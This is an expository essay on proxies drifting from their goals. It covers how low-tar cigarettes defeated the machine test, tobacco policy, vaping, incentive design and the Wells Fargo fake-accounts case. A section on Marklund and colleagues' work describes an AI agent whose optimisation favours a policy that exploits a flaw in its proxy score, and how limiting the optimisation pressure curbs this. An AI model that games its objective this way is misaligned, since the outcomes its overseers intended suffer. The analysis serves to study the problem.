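Manufacturers could lower a cigarette's reading without making its tobacco less harmful. A cigarette that burned faster gave the machine fewer puffs. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco that a person could still smoke. The most important change was a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. The machine held the cigarette without covering these holes. In a sample of 32 American brands, this air made up between 0% and 83% of each puff.

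Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they took larger puffs, puffed more often or smoked more cigarettes. Tar came with the nicotine in a fairly constant ratio, so they got their usual dose of tar as well. If a fraction d of each puff is air from the holes, matching the smoke in an undiluted 35-millilitre puff takes a puff of

35 / (1 − d) millilitres

| Brand | Air from filter holes | Puff needed |
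|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100s | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100s | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers took puffs of 43 millilitres on average and waited 34 seconds between them, compared with the machine's 58. A smoker of Marlboro Lights could therefore make up for the holes with a nearly ordinary puff. Diluted smoke was also less harsh and easier to draw, so a large puff could feel mild.

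**Covering the holes mattered mainly for the lowest-tar brands.** The holes were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the end of the filter, where lips and fingers could easily block them. Hardly anyone could take a 206-millilitre puff, so blocking the holes was a more practical way to get nicotine from a Carlton. In one experiment, smokers who covered a Carlton's holes with their lips more than tripled their exposure to carbon monoxide from the smoke. In another, covering the holes of a Marlboro Light made no difference. Smokers of the most popular brands seem to have compensated mainly by taking larger puffs, although popular accounts of low-tar cigarettes often emphasise the blocked holes.

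Researchers disagreed about how often smokers blocked the holes. Independent studies of tar stains found signs of blocking on more than half of the filters collected. An industry study of 900 British filters looked for traces of saliva and found them on 15%, though that method misses holes covered by dry fingers. The National Cancer Institute points out that averages across all brands hid how much deeper smokers put the lowest-tar cigarettes into their mouths. In a Swiss study by British American Tobacco, smokers put their lips beyond the holes 43% of the time with a 1-milligram brand and 22% with a full-strength one.

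The companies knew that people would compensate. In 1975 a Philip Morris study found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as those smoking regular Marlboros. A British American Tobacco document from 1984 proposed designs that would let smokers get much more than the machine did, "irrespective of the ethics involved". When Brown & Williamson introduced a filter with plastic channels that collapsed easily in the mouth, its competitors complained to the FTC that the 1-milligram rating was false. The courts agreed that the test couldn't properly measure that filter. All the companies benefited from the test's flaws, but they would evidently report a rival that gained too much from them.

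#### Why disease did not fall with tar

Studies of several populations in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. If the cigarettes were responsible for the difference, lung cancer rates should have fallen as almost everyone switched. Instead, they rose among white American men until 1990, and among women they were still rising in 2001. Two American Cancer Society studies, more than 20 years apart, also showed that the risk for smokers had increased, even after adjusting for how much and how long they had smoked.

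The National Cancer Institute suggests two ways the earlier studies could have been misleading. People who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit later, and many studies didn't check again whether they still smoked. The studies also usually compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. Suppose someone switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 lights and takes in the same amount of smoke. Comparing them with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes will make it look as if the lights cut their smoke intake by 20%, when it hasn't changed.

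The Institute concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had not demonstrably benefited public health, but left open whether people who had smoked only low-tar cigarettes might fare differently. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report went further, concluding that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer that forms in mucus-producing cells. Ventilated filters may have contributed, perhaps because deeper puffs carry smoke further into the lungs, but the report described the evidence for their role as only suggestive.

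Low-tar brands probably also kept some people smoking who would otherwise have quit. The National Cancer Institute found that companies marketed these brands to smokers who were thinking of quitting. Switching to them instead of quitting could be deadly, even if they were no more harmful than the smokers' old cigarettes.

#### Withdrawing the test

The FTC began to have serious doubts in the 1990s. It asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts in 1994, proposed changes to the test in 1997 and asked the health department for a review in 1998. The Institute published its conclusions in 2001, but the FTC didn't withdraw its guidance until November 2008, 42 years after issuing it.

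All four major American manufacturers objected that consumers would have no way to compare brands without a single test, and argued that the FTC should wait for a better one. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own method. The FTC answered in its Federal Register notice that scientists had not agreed on a replacement and that nobody knew when they would. The existing test did make brands comparable, but only by how they performed in a machine, and the FTC found the figures likely to mislead people who expected proportionately less tar from a lower-rated cigarette.

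Congress banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packs starting in 2010. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, but smokers could still recognise the packs by their colour.

### What reduced smoking

The more successful measures made cigarettes more expensive, less convenient or less visible. Their effects were easier to check than a claim about tar, because governments could count the cigarettes sold and ask people whether they smoked.

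#### Taxes

A 2011 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that a 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%. About half of this comes from fewer people smoking, and the rest from smokers cutting down. Estimates for poorer countries vary more, but many are around 5%. Young people, who have less money and weaker habits, tend to respond more strongly.

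Governments also gain revenue from raising tobacco taxes, because sales fall by a smaller percentage than prices rise. Suppose people buy 100 million packs a year at $8 each, including $3 of tax. If the government raises the tax by $1.60 and shops pass it all on, the price rises by 20% and sales fall by about 8%, to 92 million. Tax revenue grows from $300 million to about $423 million.

Doll and Hill noted that after Britain raised tobacco duty sharply in 1947, many people smoked much less at first but often returned partly or completely to their usual amount within months. In the American sales data that Becker, Grossman and Murphy analysed, however, people responded more to a lasting price rise in the long run than in the short run, which suggests that the British relapse is not the general pattern.

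Tobacco companies responded to higher taxes with discounts, which now account for most of what they spend on marketing cigarettes in the United States. Very high taxes also make smuggling more profitable. In Australia, where a legal pack can cost more than A$40, tobacco tax revenue more than halved in the five years after 2019–20 as the black market grew, though some of that loss came from people quitting or switching to vapes.

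#### Smoke-free laws

Ireland banned smoking in nearly all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004, and many countries followed. In 2002, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower there, and that those who still smoked did so less, by about three cigarettes a day.

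A larger review by Kate Frazer and colleagues in 2016 covered 77 studies of national and regional smoking bans. It found consistent evidence of fewer hospital admissions for heart disease, but mixed evidence on whether the bans reduced the number of smokers. The bans probably benefit people who breathe in others' smoke more reliably than they benefit smokers.

#### Advertising limits

In 1967 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Between 1966 and 1970, cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7%. Congress then banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio from January 1971. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too, because stations no longer had cigarette advertisements to balance, and by 1973 consumption per adult had risen by about 4%. The tobacco companies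 had offered to stop advertising on television and radio, while the broadcasters, who stood to lose the revenue, fought the ban in court.

Partial advertising bans leave tobacco companies free to shift their spending to forms of marketing that are still allowed. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka studied data for 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992 and estimated that comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by about 6%, while limited bans had little or no effect.

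#### Lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

Individual smokers had sued tobacco companies since the 1950s and almost always lost, partly because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. In the 1990s state governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The plaintiff in these cases was a state rather than a smoker, so the defence that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke didn't work.

Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards, and close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. The lawsuits also forced the companies to release internal documents. By 2001 the public could read about 33 million pages online, according to the National Cancer Institute, whose study of low-tar cigarettes relied on them.

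The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after the settlement, about a fifth of the typical price. Given how smokers usually respond to price increases, that would reduce consumption by roughly 8%, so the settlement worked partly as a tax that did not require a vote.

The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, because their annual payments fall when fewer people smoke. Most states have spent only a small part of the money on helping people quit or preventing others from starting.

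### Sixty years of decline

In the United States, 42% of adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% in 2023. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits the early findings of Doll's group with a large influence on the decline. That is plausible, but American governments and regulators took a long time to act on the evidence.

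| Step in the United States | Years after the 1950 studies | Main resistance | Adults smoking at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 14 | Cigarette companies | 42% |
| Broadcast advertising ban, 1971 | 21 | Broadcasters | 37% |
| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | 48 | Cigarette companies | 24% |
| FTC withdraws its tar guidance, 2008 | 58 | The four largest manufacturers | 21% |
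| Food and Drug Administration gains authority over tobacco, 2009 | 59 | Most manufacturers, but not Philip Morris | 21% |

The effects of these steps are hard to separate because the steps overlapped and smoking also became less socially acceptable. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented about eight million early deaths in the United States since 1964. Their estimate depends on a guess about how many people would have smoked without any of these measures. Smoking killed nearly 18 million Americans over the same period.

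Marie Ng and colleagues estimate that the share of men worldwide who smoked every day fell from 41% in 1980 to 31% in 2012, and the share of women from 11% to 6%. Because the population grew, the number of daily smokers still rose from 721 million to 967 million. The World Health Organization (WHO), which counts all forms of tobacco, estimates that the number of users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to about 1.2 billion, or roughly one adult in five, in 2024.

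#### The WHO treaty

The WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005 and now has 183 parties. It commits them to measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free public places and advertising bans, and to protecting health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

Studies disagree about how much difference the treaty has made. In 2017 Shannon Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell by about 1.6 percentage points more for each additional measure a country fully adopted. In 2019 Steven Hoffman and colleagues found no change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after countries adopted the treaty in 2003. Consumption fell faster in rich countries but rose in poorer ones. Both results could be right, since signing the treaty does little in a country that doesn't carry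 out its measures.

### Ending sales and lowering nicotine

Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal to sell tobacco at any age to people born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the updated version of the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). It will also be illegal for adults to buy it for them. The government's announcement, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), reports about 80,000 deaths from smoking a year in the UK.

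The effect will be slow because everyone who can already buy cigarettes legally will still be able to. Government modelling reported in Rigley's *Last generation of smokers* projects that the number of smokers will fall from about 5.5 million in 2023 to 700,000 in 2056, and that the law will prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. That is roughly as many deaths as smoking now causes in the whole UK in two years. The number is small for such a long period partly because people who start smoking at 18 and die from it mostly die late in life.

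New Zealand passed a similar ban in December 2022, with the same birth-date cutoff. The law would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco by about 90% and removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before it took effect, arguing that the measures would encourage a black market. Its finance minister had also said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts, so the government was less willing to lose smokers because of the same revenue that had made earlier governments willing to tax cigarettes.

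Driss Ait Ouakrim and colleagues had attributed most of the health gains they expected from New Zealand's law to the nicotine limit, based on their modelling. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. It projected that nearly 13 million smokers would quit within a year of the limit taking effect, and that by 2100, 48 million young people would have avoided starting.

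A nicotine limit differs from low tar because it restricts the nicotine in the tobacco instead of the amount a machine draws out of it. The National Cancer Institute reports that brands with a machine-measured yield of only 0.1 milligrams of nicotine still contained about 9 to 11 milligrams per cigarette, so smokers could get much more than 0.1 milligrams by puffing harder. Under the FDA's limit, a cigarette with 0.7 grams of tobacco would contain about 0.5 milligrams. It would take about 20 of these to match the nicotine in one ordinary cigarette.

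In a 2015 trial, Eric Donny and colleagues gave 840 smokers cigarettes with different nicotine levels for six weeks. By the end, those given the lowest-nicotine cigarettes smoked about 15 a day, compared with 21 for those given cigarettes with normal levels, so they didn't compensate by smoking more. However, many participants also smoked ordinary cigarettes during the trial. The effect of a national nicotine limit would depend on how many people bought from a black market instead.

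### The dispute over vapes and nicotine pouches

Smokers become addicted to nicotine, but most of the disease comes from burning tobacco. Vapes heat a liquid into an aerosol, and nicotine pouches sit under the lip, so neither burns anything. Supporters of *harm reduction* want smokers who can't or won't quit nicotine to switch to these products. Opponents worry that the products will addict people who would never have smoked, and that companies are again reassuring smokers who might otherwise have quit.

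Randomised trials support the claim that vapes help people stop smoking. In a 2019 British trial by Peter Hajek and colleagues, 18% of smokers given vapes had stopped a year later, compared with 10% of those given nicotine patches, gum or similar products. Reviews of all the trials suggest that vapes lead to about three or four extra quitters for every 100 people. Most of those who quit in Hajek's vaping group were still vaping after a year, which matters if the aim is to end addiction as well as smoking.

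The low-tar episode is a good reason to measure what people take in instead of relying on tests of the product. Lion Shahab and colleagues did this in 2017 and found that former smokers who used only vapes had about as much nicotine in their bodies as smokers, but 97% less of a marker for one potent lung carcinogen. Low-tar cigarettes never separated nicotine from carcinogens in this way. People who both smoked and vaped had carcinogen levels similar to those of people who only smoked, so the benefit seems to depend on switching completely.

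These measurements can't reveal the effects of 40 years of vaping. In 2016 Britain's Royal College of Physicians thought the long-term harm was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm from smoking. Critics reply that this was a judgement, made before anyone could have observed the long-term effects.

How much new users matter depends on that figure. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, one smoker who switches offsets the harm to 19 people who take up vaping but would otherwise have used nothing (0.95/0.05). If vaping does 30% of the harm, the number falls to about two. It falls further if some of the new vapers go on to smoke. Vaping among American high-school students reached 27.5% in 2019 but fell to 7.8% by 2024, and teenage smoking kept falling throughout. Vaping therefore probably did not lead huge numbers of teenagers to smoke, although smoking might have fallen even faster without it.

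Britain is trying to keep vapes available to smokers while making them harder for children to get. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) announced new restrictions in October. The Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 also allows ministers to ban vape advertising and restrict packaging and flashy displays. The advertising rules, though, need further regulations before they take effect (Hart, *Tobacco And Vapes Act 2026 Becomes Law*, 2026).

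Parts of the industry welcomed the law. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Nixon (2026), the head of Philip Morris International's British business, called it a step forward for regulation. *UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill Officially Becomes Law* (Tobacco Reporter, 2026) quotes an executive at the nicotine retailer Haypp, who said that keeping products from children while letting adults switch would be a "win-win". Both companies sell alternatives to cigarettes, so they stand to profit from smokers who switch. That is a reason to want evidence from people without a stake in the answer, though the argument may still be right.

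In the United States, companies need the FDA's permission to sell a new nicotine product. The FDA (2026) announced in September that it was considering changes to this system, which also faces a legal challenge in Texas. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine products* (2026) argues that the agency has a large backlog and routinely misses a legal deadline, and that faster approval could help smokers switch. Earlier in the year, Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice's *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (2026) reported that current and former officials expected looser rules to bring potentially hundreds more vapes and pouches to the market.

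The agency has meanwhile sought more power over illegal products. In June the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign products, including vapes that appeal to children. In December it proposed procedures for holding suspect products, including unauthorised ones, for up to 30 days, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Proposes Rule to Detain Potentially Violative Tobacco Products* (2026).

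Easier approval and stricter enforcement could work well together if smokers move to legal products that are much less harmful. The FDA could test this by checking whether people who buy the new products stop smoking. It can't tell from sales figures alone, because a company earns money from a pouch whether the buyer has given up cigarettes, uses it between cigarettes or has never smoked.

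## What keeps a proxy tied to its goal

An overseer that has to use an imperfect proxy can still limit the damage. It can attach smaller rewards to the proxy, choose one that is hard to fake, replace it when it fails, or stop optimizing for it before it drifts too far from the goal. The overseer may also face outside pressure, such as from a market, to notice when a proxy has failed. Each of these remedies depends on conditions that many real overseers can't meet.

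### Paying less for the proxy

A bonus makes people do more of whatever earns it, including things that don't serve the goal. The economist George Baker worked out how large a bonus should be when the measure it is based on is distorted in this way.

Suppose a bank pays its staff a bonus of b for each new account. An employee can open accounts that customers want, each worth 1 to the bank, or accounts that nobody wants, each worth nothing. Opening n accounts of either kind costs the employee n²/2 in effort. The employee stops when one more account would take more effort than the bonus is worth, which happens at b accounts of each kind. The useful accounts bring in b, and the effort on both kinds together costs b². The total gain is

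b − b²

The employee's effort counts because the bank must pay enough to make the job worth taking. The gain is largest when the bonus b is 0.5, half of what a useful account is worth to the bank. If unwanted accounts were impossible, the best bonus would be 1, but when they are possible, a bonus of 1 reduces the gain to zero. If each unwanted account also does c worth of damage to the bank, the best bonus is (1 − c)/2, and once c reaches 1 the bank should pay no bonus.

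In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a related model in which work on one task takes attention away from other tasks. If the bank can count new accounts but can't measure good advice, a bonus for accounts will reduce the advice customers get, even if every account is genuine. When the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed wage can be the best contract. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured work and hard-to-measure work into separate jobs, so that a strong bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other.

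Adding another measure may only move the problem to that measure. John and colleagues describe a large bank that began paying branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches.

A fixed wage works only if people will do decent work without a bonus. In the calculation above, an employee with no bonus does nothing, but Holmström and Milgrom assumed that workers willingly put in some effort, which is realistic for many jobs. John and colleagues add that bonuses can undermine people's interest in the purpose of their work. Tumours have no equivalent of a fixed wage, because a cell lineage that divides faster becomes more common whether or not anyone wants to reward it.

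### Proxies that are hard to fake

Biologists call a signal an *index* if it can't be faked because it is physically linked to the quality it signals. For example, a tiger shows its size by scratching a tree as high as it can reach, because a smaller tiger can't reach as high. Unlike a smoking machine's readings, chemical traces in a smoker's body come close to being an index of how much smoke the person took in.

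A proxy can be less closely tied to its goal than it seems. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and biologists have often considered the red and yellow pigments called carotenoids a reliable sign of fitness. John and colleagues report that some male fish make other pigments, which may take fewer resources to produce, and that some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. Females can't always distinguish these males from those with more carotenoids.

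A signal that anyone could fake may still be reliable if fakers would lose more than they gain. Suppose that being chosen as a mate is worth 10 points to a male, and that each unit of a display takes away 3 points from a healthy male and 6 from a weak one. If females accept only males with at least two units, a healthy male loses 6 points to the display and has a net gain of 4. A weak male would lose 12 and have a net loss of 2, so he does better not to try.

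The display is reliable because it is harder for weak males to produce than for healthy ones, not simply because it is hard to produce. If a mutation reduced the burden on weak males to 3 a unit, they would display as much as healthy ones. Females could then no longer use the display to tell the two apart, though every male would still bear the burden of producing it. An overseer who relies on such a signal therefore has to keep checking whether someone has found an easier way to produce it.

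Biologists disagree about how common honest costly signals are. Some expect natural selection to have eliminated most unreliable signals, because females deceived by them leave fewer descendants. Others reject this as a general principle. John and colleagues observe that a researcher's conclusion often depends on which parts of the system they assume have already stopped changing.

### Replacing the proxy

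Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed proxy eventually drains resources from whatever the proxy leaves out. They also considered an overseer who can change the proxy at regular intervals. The overseer calculates the *sensitivity* of each feature of the world, which is the value that a small increase in the feature would add per unit of budget used. The overseer puts the most sensitive features into the proxy, lets the optimiser run for a short time and then recalculates.

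In Neth's example, value is x + y and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the optimiser has been maximising x and has reached x = 4 and y = 2, for a value of 6. A small increase in x now uses four times as much of the budget as the same increase in y, because 2⁴ is four times 2². That makes y four times as sensitive, so the overseer switches the proxy to y. The optimiser then raises y and cuts x to stay within the budget, and value rises to its maximum of 6.64 when both are about 3.32. If the overseer doesn't step in then, the optimiser will keep raising y until x is zero and value has fallen to 4.25.

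The optimiser must therefore make only small changes between the overseer's interventions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also requires an overseer who can see the whole state of the world, and an optimiser that destroys nothing without gaining from it and stops when told to. Under those conditions, value keeps improving until the most sensitive features are equally sensitive. In a stricter version, the optimiser trades only between the most and least sensitive features, holds everything else constant, and reaches the best possible state.

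Neth objects that the overseer would have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to value. Overseers use proxies because they can't do that. It is also hard to hold everything else constant without being able to measure it.

This seems right about the guarantee, but an overseer may be able to use the idea with much less information. In the example, the overseer only needs to know that y is now more valuable than x for the same resources. A university department that counts publications may notice that its papers have become trivial and start counting something else. Neth accepts that changing proxies or using several at once can sometimes help, though even several may miss something important.

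#### The proxy treadmill

The components will adapt to the new proxy too. Dakota McCoy and David Haig named the *proxy treadmill*, the cycle in which components exploit a proxy, the overseeing system changes it, and the components exploit the new version.

Their main example, which John and colleagues summarise, is early pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers' bodies originally used luteinising hormone as a sign of whether an embryo was viable, and ended pregnancies that seemed likely to fail. Embryos then evolved their own hormone, chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics luteinising hormone. Embryos that made more chorionic gonadotropin were more likely to survive, whatever their quality. Mothers evolved to require more of it, and embryos evolved to make more.

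Embryos now produce enormous amounts of the hormone. Mutations have also altered its structure so that it lasts longer in the mother's blood, which raises its concentration even if the embryo makes no more of it. McCoy and Haig inferred this history from traces in the genomes of living species, so the number and order of the rounds are uncertain.

A proxy can stay useful despite a treadmill. If every embryo doubled its output and mothers doubled the amount they required, mothers would reject the same embryos as before. The proxy gets worse if weak embryos can raise their output more easily than strong ones, or if the scale has a maximum. When most students get the highest grade, for example, employers can't use grades to tell them apart, and may look at other things, such as extracurricular activities.

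Sometimes an overseer would be worse off if it changed its proxy alone. John and colleagues write that Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. A peahen that preferred small tails would face a similar problem, because her sons would tend to have small tails and other peahens would reject them.

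### Limiting the pressure

An overseer can also keep the same proxy but stop optimizing it before it does harm. In the version Neth describes, the overseer stops when things start getting worse, tries to construct a better proxy and begins again. The overseer needs to know only whether value is rising or falling, which is much less information than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule requires. But this approach also guarantees less, since value may fall from the start, and it fails if the harm is slow or hard to see.

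Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest restricting what the optimiser may change. If it doesn't change any feature the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably built proxy is also a gain in the true goal. But an overseer who forgot to include a feature in the proxy may also forget to protect it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that some limited optimisation can be better than none, even if the overseer has conveyed very little about the goal. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their optimiser is an AI agent that chooses a policy, meaning a complete plan of behaviour, and gets a score that depends on the outcome. They compare it with a baseline that picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the goal.

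The agent chooses a probability for each policy so as to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from the baseline)

λ is the optimisation pressure, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The solution is each policy's baseline probability multiplied by e^(λ × its score), with the results scaled to add up to 1.

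For example, suppose the baseline gives equal probability to 1,000 policies. Of these, 899 achieve nothing, with a proxy score and a true value of 0. Another 100 are useful, with a score and a true value of 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its score is 2 but its true value is −10.

| Pressure (e^λ) | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the harmful policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
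| 1 (baseline) | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| 100 | 48% | 48% | −4.3 |

A little pressure nearly doubles the average value because 100 policies are useful and only one is harmful. As the pressure grows, the harmful policy's higher score outweighs its rarity.

The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the baseline differ in their true value, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing. It proves that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but doesn't show how to find them. If the overseer picks a proxy that is negatively related to the goal, even gentle pressure will do harm.

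Marklund and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will do worse than the baseline unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about the goal. This result relies on much stronger assumptions. Its basic form assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second form allows learning within known groups of outcomes but not between them. Human preferences are probably more regular than that, because someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The Goldilocks result doesn't need this assumption, but an overseer who limits the agent also gives up some of the good it could have done.

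### Pressure from a higher level

The people who choose a proxy often have to meet a target themselves. Suppose a company pays its sales staff a bonus for each telephone call and judges the sales department by revenue. If the staff start making short, useless calls, revenue will fall, so the department's managers have a reason to change the bonus. If the managers inflate revenue with an accounting trick, profit will fall, so senior management has a reason to stop them. If nobody acts, the company may go bankrupt.

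John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*. Pressure on the highest proxy, in this case profit, limits how far all the lower ones can drift. Some economists have gone further and treated a practice's survival in real firms as evidence that it is the best available, but that assumes competition has already had time to eliminate worse ones.

#### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo gave branch staff quotas for selling extra products to its customers. The goal was profit, and the proxy was the number of products sold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes sales goals so unrealistic that thousands of employees improperly provided millions of accounts or products. Many customers had not agreed to them.

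The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2016) reports the bank's estimate that employees had opened more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Fortune (2016) breaks this down into about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applications for 565,000 credit cards. In 2017, after reviewing a longer period, Wells Fargo raised its estimate to about 3.5 million.

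Money in a new account would normally be good evidence that the customer wanted the account, because it seems hard to fake. But employees faked it easily by moving money from the customer's existing accounts, and some also made up PINs and email addresses.

A fake account earns a bank very little, so if the cascade explanation is right, senior managers should have had a reason to act. The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* (2020) reports that, according to the bank's settlement with the government, its leaders knew of illegal behaviour as early as 2002 but didn't stop it until 2016. In the five years before 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over this behaviour but kept the quotas.

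Market pressure gave management little reason to do more. The fake accounts brought in millions of dollars in improper fees and interest, but the bank made billions in annual profit, so the accounts were never going to bankrupt it or visibly change its results much. Customers who didn't know about the accounts couldn't leave in protest.

Delaware Business Now's *Wells Fargo to pay $100 million fine for secretly adding accounts* (2016) notes that Wall Street had long praised the bank's success in cross-selling. The government later charged the bank with misleading investors about those results, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to DOJ, SEC over fake accounts* (2020). The investors who were supposed to discipline management were therefore judging it partly by the failing proxy, using numbers that branch staff were faking.

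The correction came from outside Wells Fargo. The Los Angeles Times reported on sales pressure in its branches in 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million, which KQED's *Wells Fargo fined $185 million over creation of fake accounts* breaks down as $100 million for the CFPB, $50 million for the city and county of Los Angeles and $35 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator. Within weeks, the bank dropped its sales quotas for branch staff.

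In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that Wells Fargo had put growth first without properly managing its risks, and that its systems had kept serious problems from reaching the board. Wells Fargo was also to replace four directors that year. Schroeder and Anand of Reuters put the cap at $1.95 trillion in assets.

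The $3 billion settlement followed in 2020 and included $500 million for investors, according to WHYY's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to resolve probes into fake accounts*. The settlement was only about 15% of one year's profit. The growth cap was probably the stronger incentive, because the bank kept losing business until it fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years, when the bank had made the required improvements and outside reviewers had assessed them (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of its order in March 2026 and noted that the repairs had taken nearly a decade (Federal Reserve, 2026).

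Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who credited the bank's management, its board and "strict supervision". Barr had been in charge of supervision, so he had an interest in crediting it, but the order of events supports him on that point. The bank kept its quotas for years after its leaders knew about the fraud, and dropped them only after investigators had made the fraud public.

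Market pressure probably helped after that, since customers and investors could react to the findings, and the bank lost two chief executives. Before 2016, however, market pressure had mostly favoured the quotas. John and colleagues' argument holds only in a weaker form. A cascade stops a failure that threatens the company's survival, but this failure harmed a great many customers without coming close to threatening the bank's survival.

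### When the highest proxy is wrong

**A cascade can only hold the lower levels to the highest proxy, so it can't correct an error in that proxy.** Competition for profit, for example, gave cigarette companies reason to stop a sales department from inventing customers or a factory from wasting tobacco. It also gave them reason to sell more cigarettes, and a better-run company would have sold them more efficiently.

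Selection between animals has the same limit. It favors animals that leave more descendants, so even strong selection does little to help someone who wants to avoid cancer at 75.

Correction then has to come from someone who judges the outcome by another standard. One way is to change the highest proxy so that the proxies below it change too. Economists recommend a Pigouvian tax, which is based on the amount of harm an activity does to others. If a factory's pollution does $2 million of damage a year, a tax that matches the damage gives the owners a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the tax. The managers will then press each department to pollute less, as they already press it to save electricity. But someone still has to estimate the damage, and the owners benefit from a low estimate.

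### What a corrector needs

Whatever corrects a drifting component needs information that the component doesn't control. Wells Fargo's investors relied on the bank's own cross-selling figures, but city lawyers and federal investigators could demand records. Researchers could establish that cigarettes cause lung cancer because they could study hospital patients and death certificates, which the tobacco companies didn't control. T cells are in a weaker position because they examine protein fragments that the cell itself displays, and some tumour cells survive by displaying fewer.

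Keeping a proxy tied to its goal takes both information and the power to act on it. Doll and Hill had strong evidence against cigarettes in 1950 but couldn't tax them or restrict their advertising. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, could limit a bank's growth for as long as it thought necessary. This power also has to survive the component's attempts to remove it, which is one reason the tobacco industry spent so much on fighting regulation.

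A corrector may have both and still do nothing, so it also needs a stake in the goal. The OCC was supervising Wells Fargo during the fraud. Its own 2017 review found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the gaming of sales incentives but had not followed them up properly. A corrector with a stake in the proxy can be worse than an indifferent one. For instance, American states that receive settlement money linked to cigarette sales lose income when people stop smoking.

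Finally, the correction has to come before the harm is irreversible. Wells Fargo could refund its customers' fees, but a smoker with lung cancer can't get their health back by quitting. By the time deaths from lung cancer had clearly risen, many other smokers already had decades of exposure. When harm is that slow, anyone who waits to see it before acting will be too late for many of the people affected. The alternative is to act on early signs, such as precancerous changes in the lungs, but these are also proxies and will sometimes be wrong.

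## The same pattern in trained AI systems

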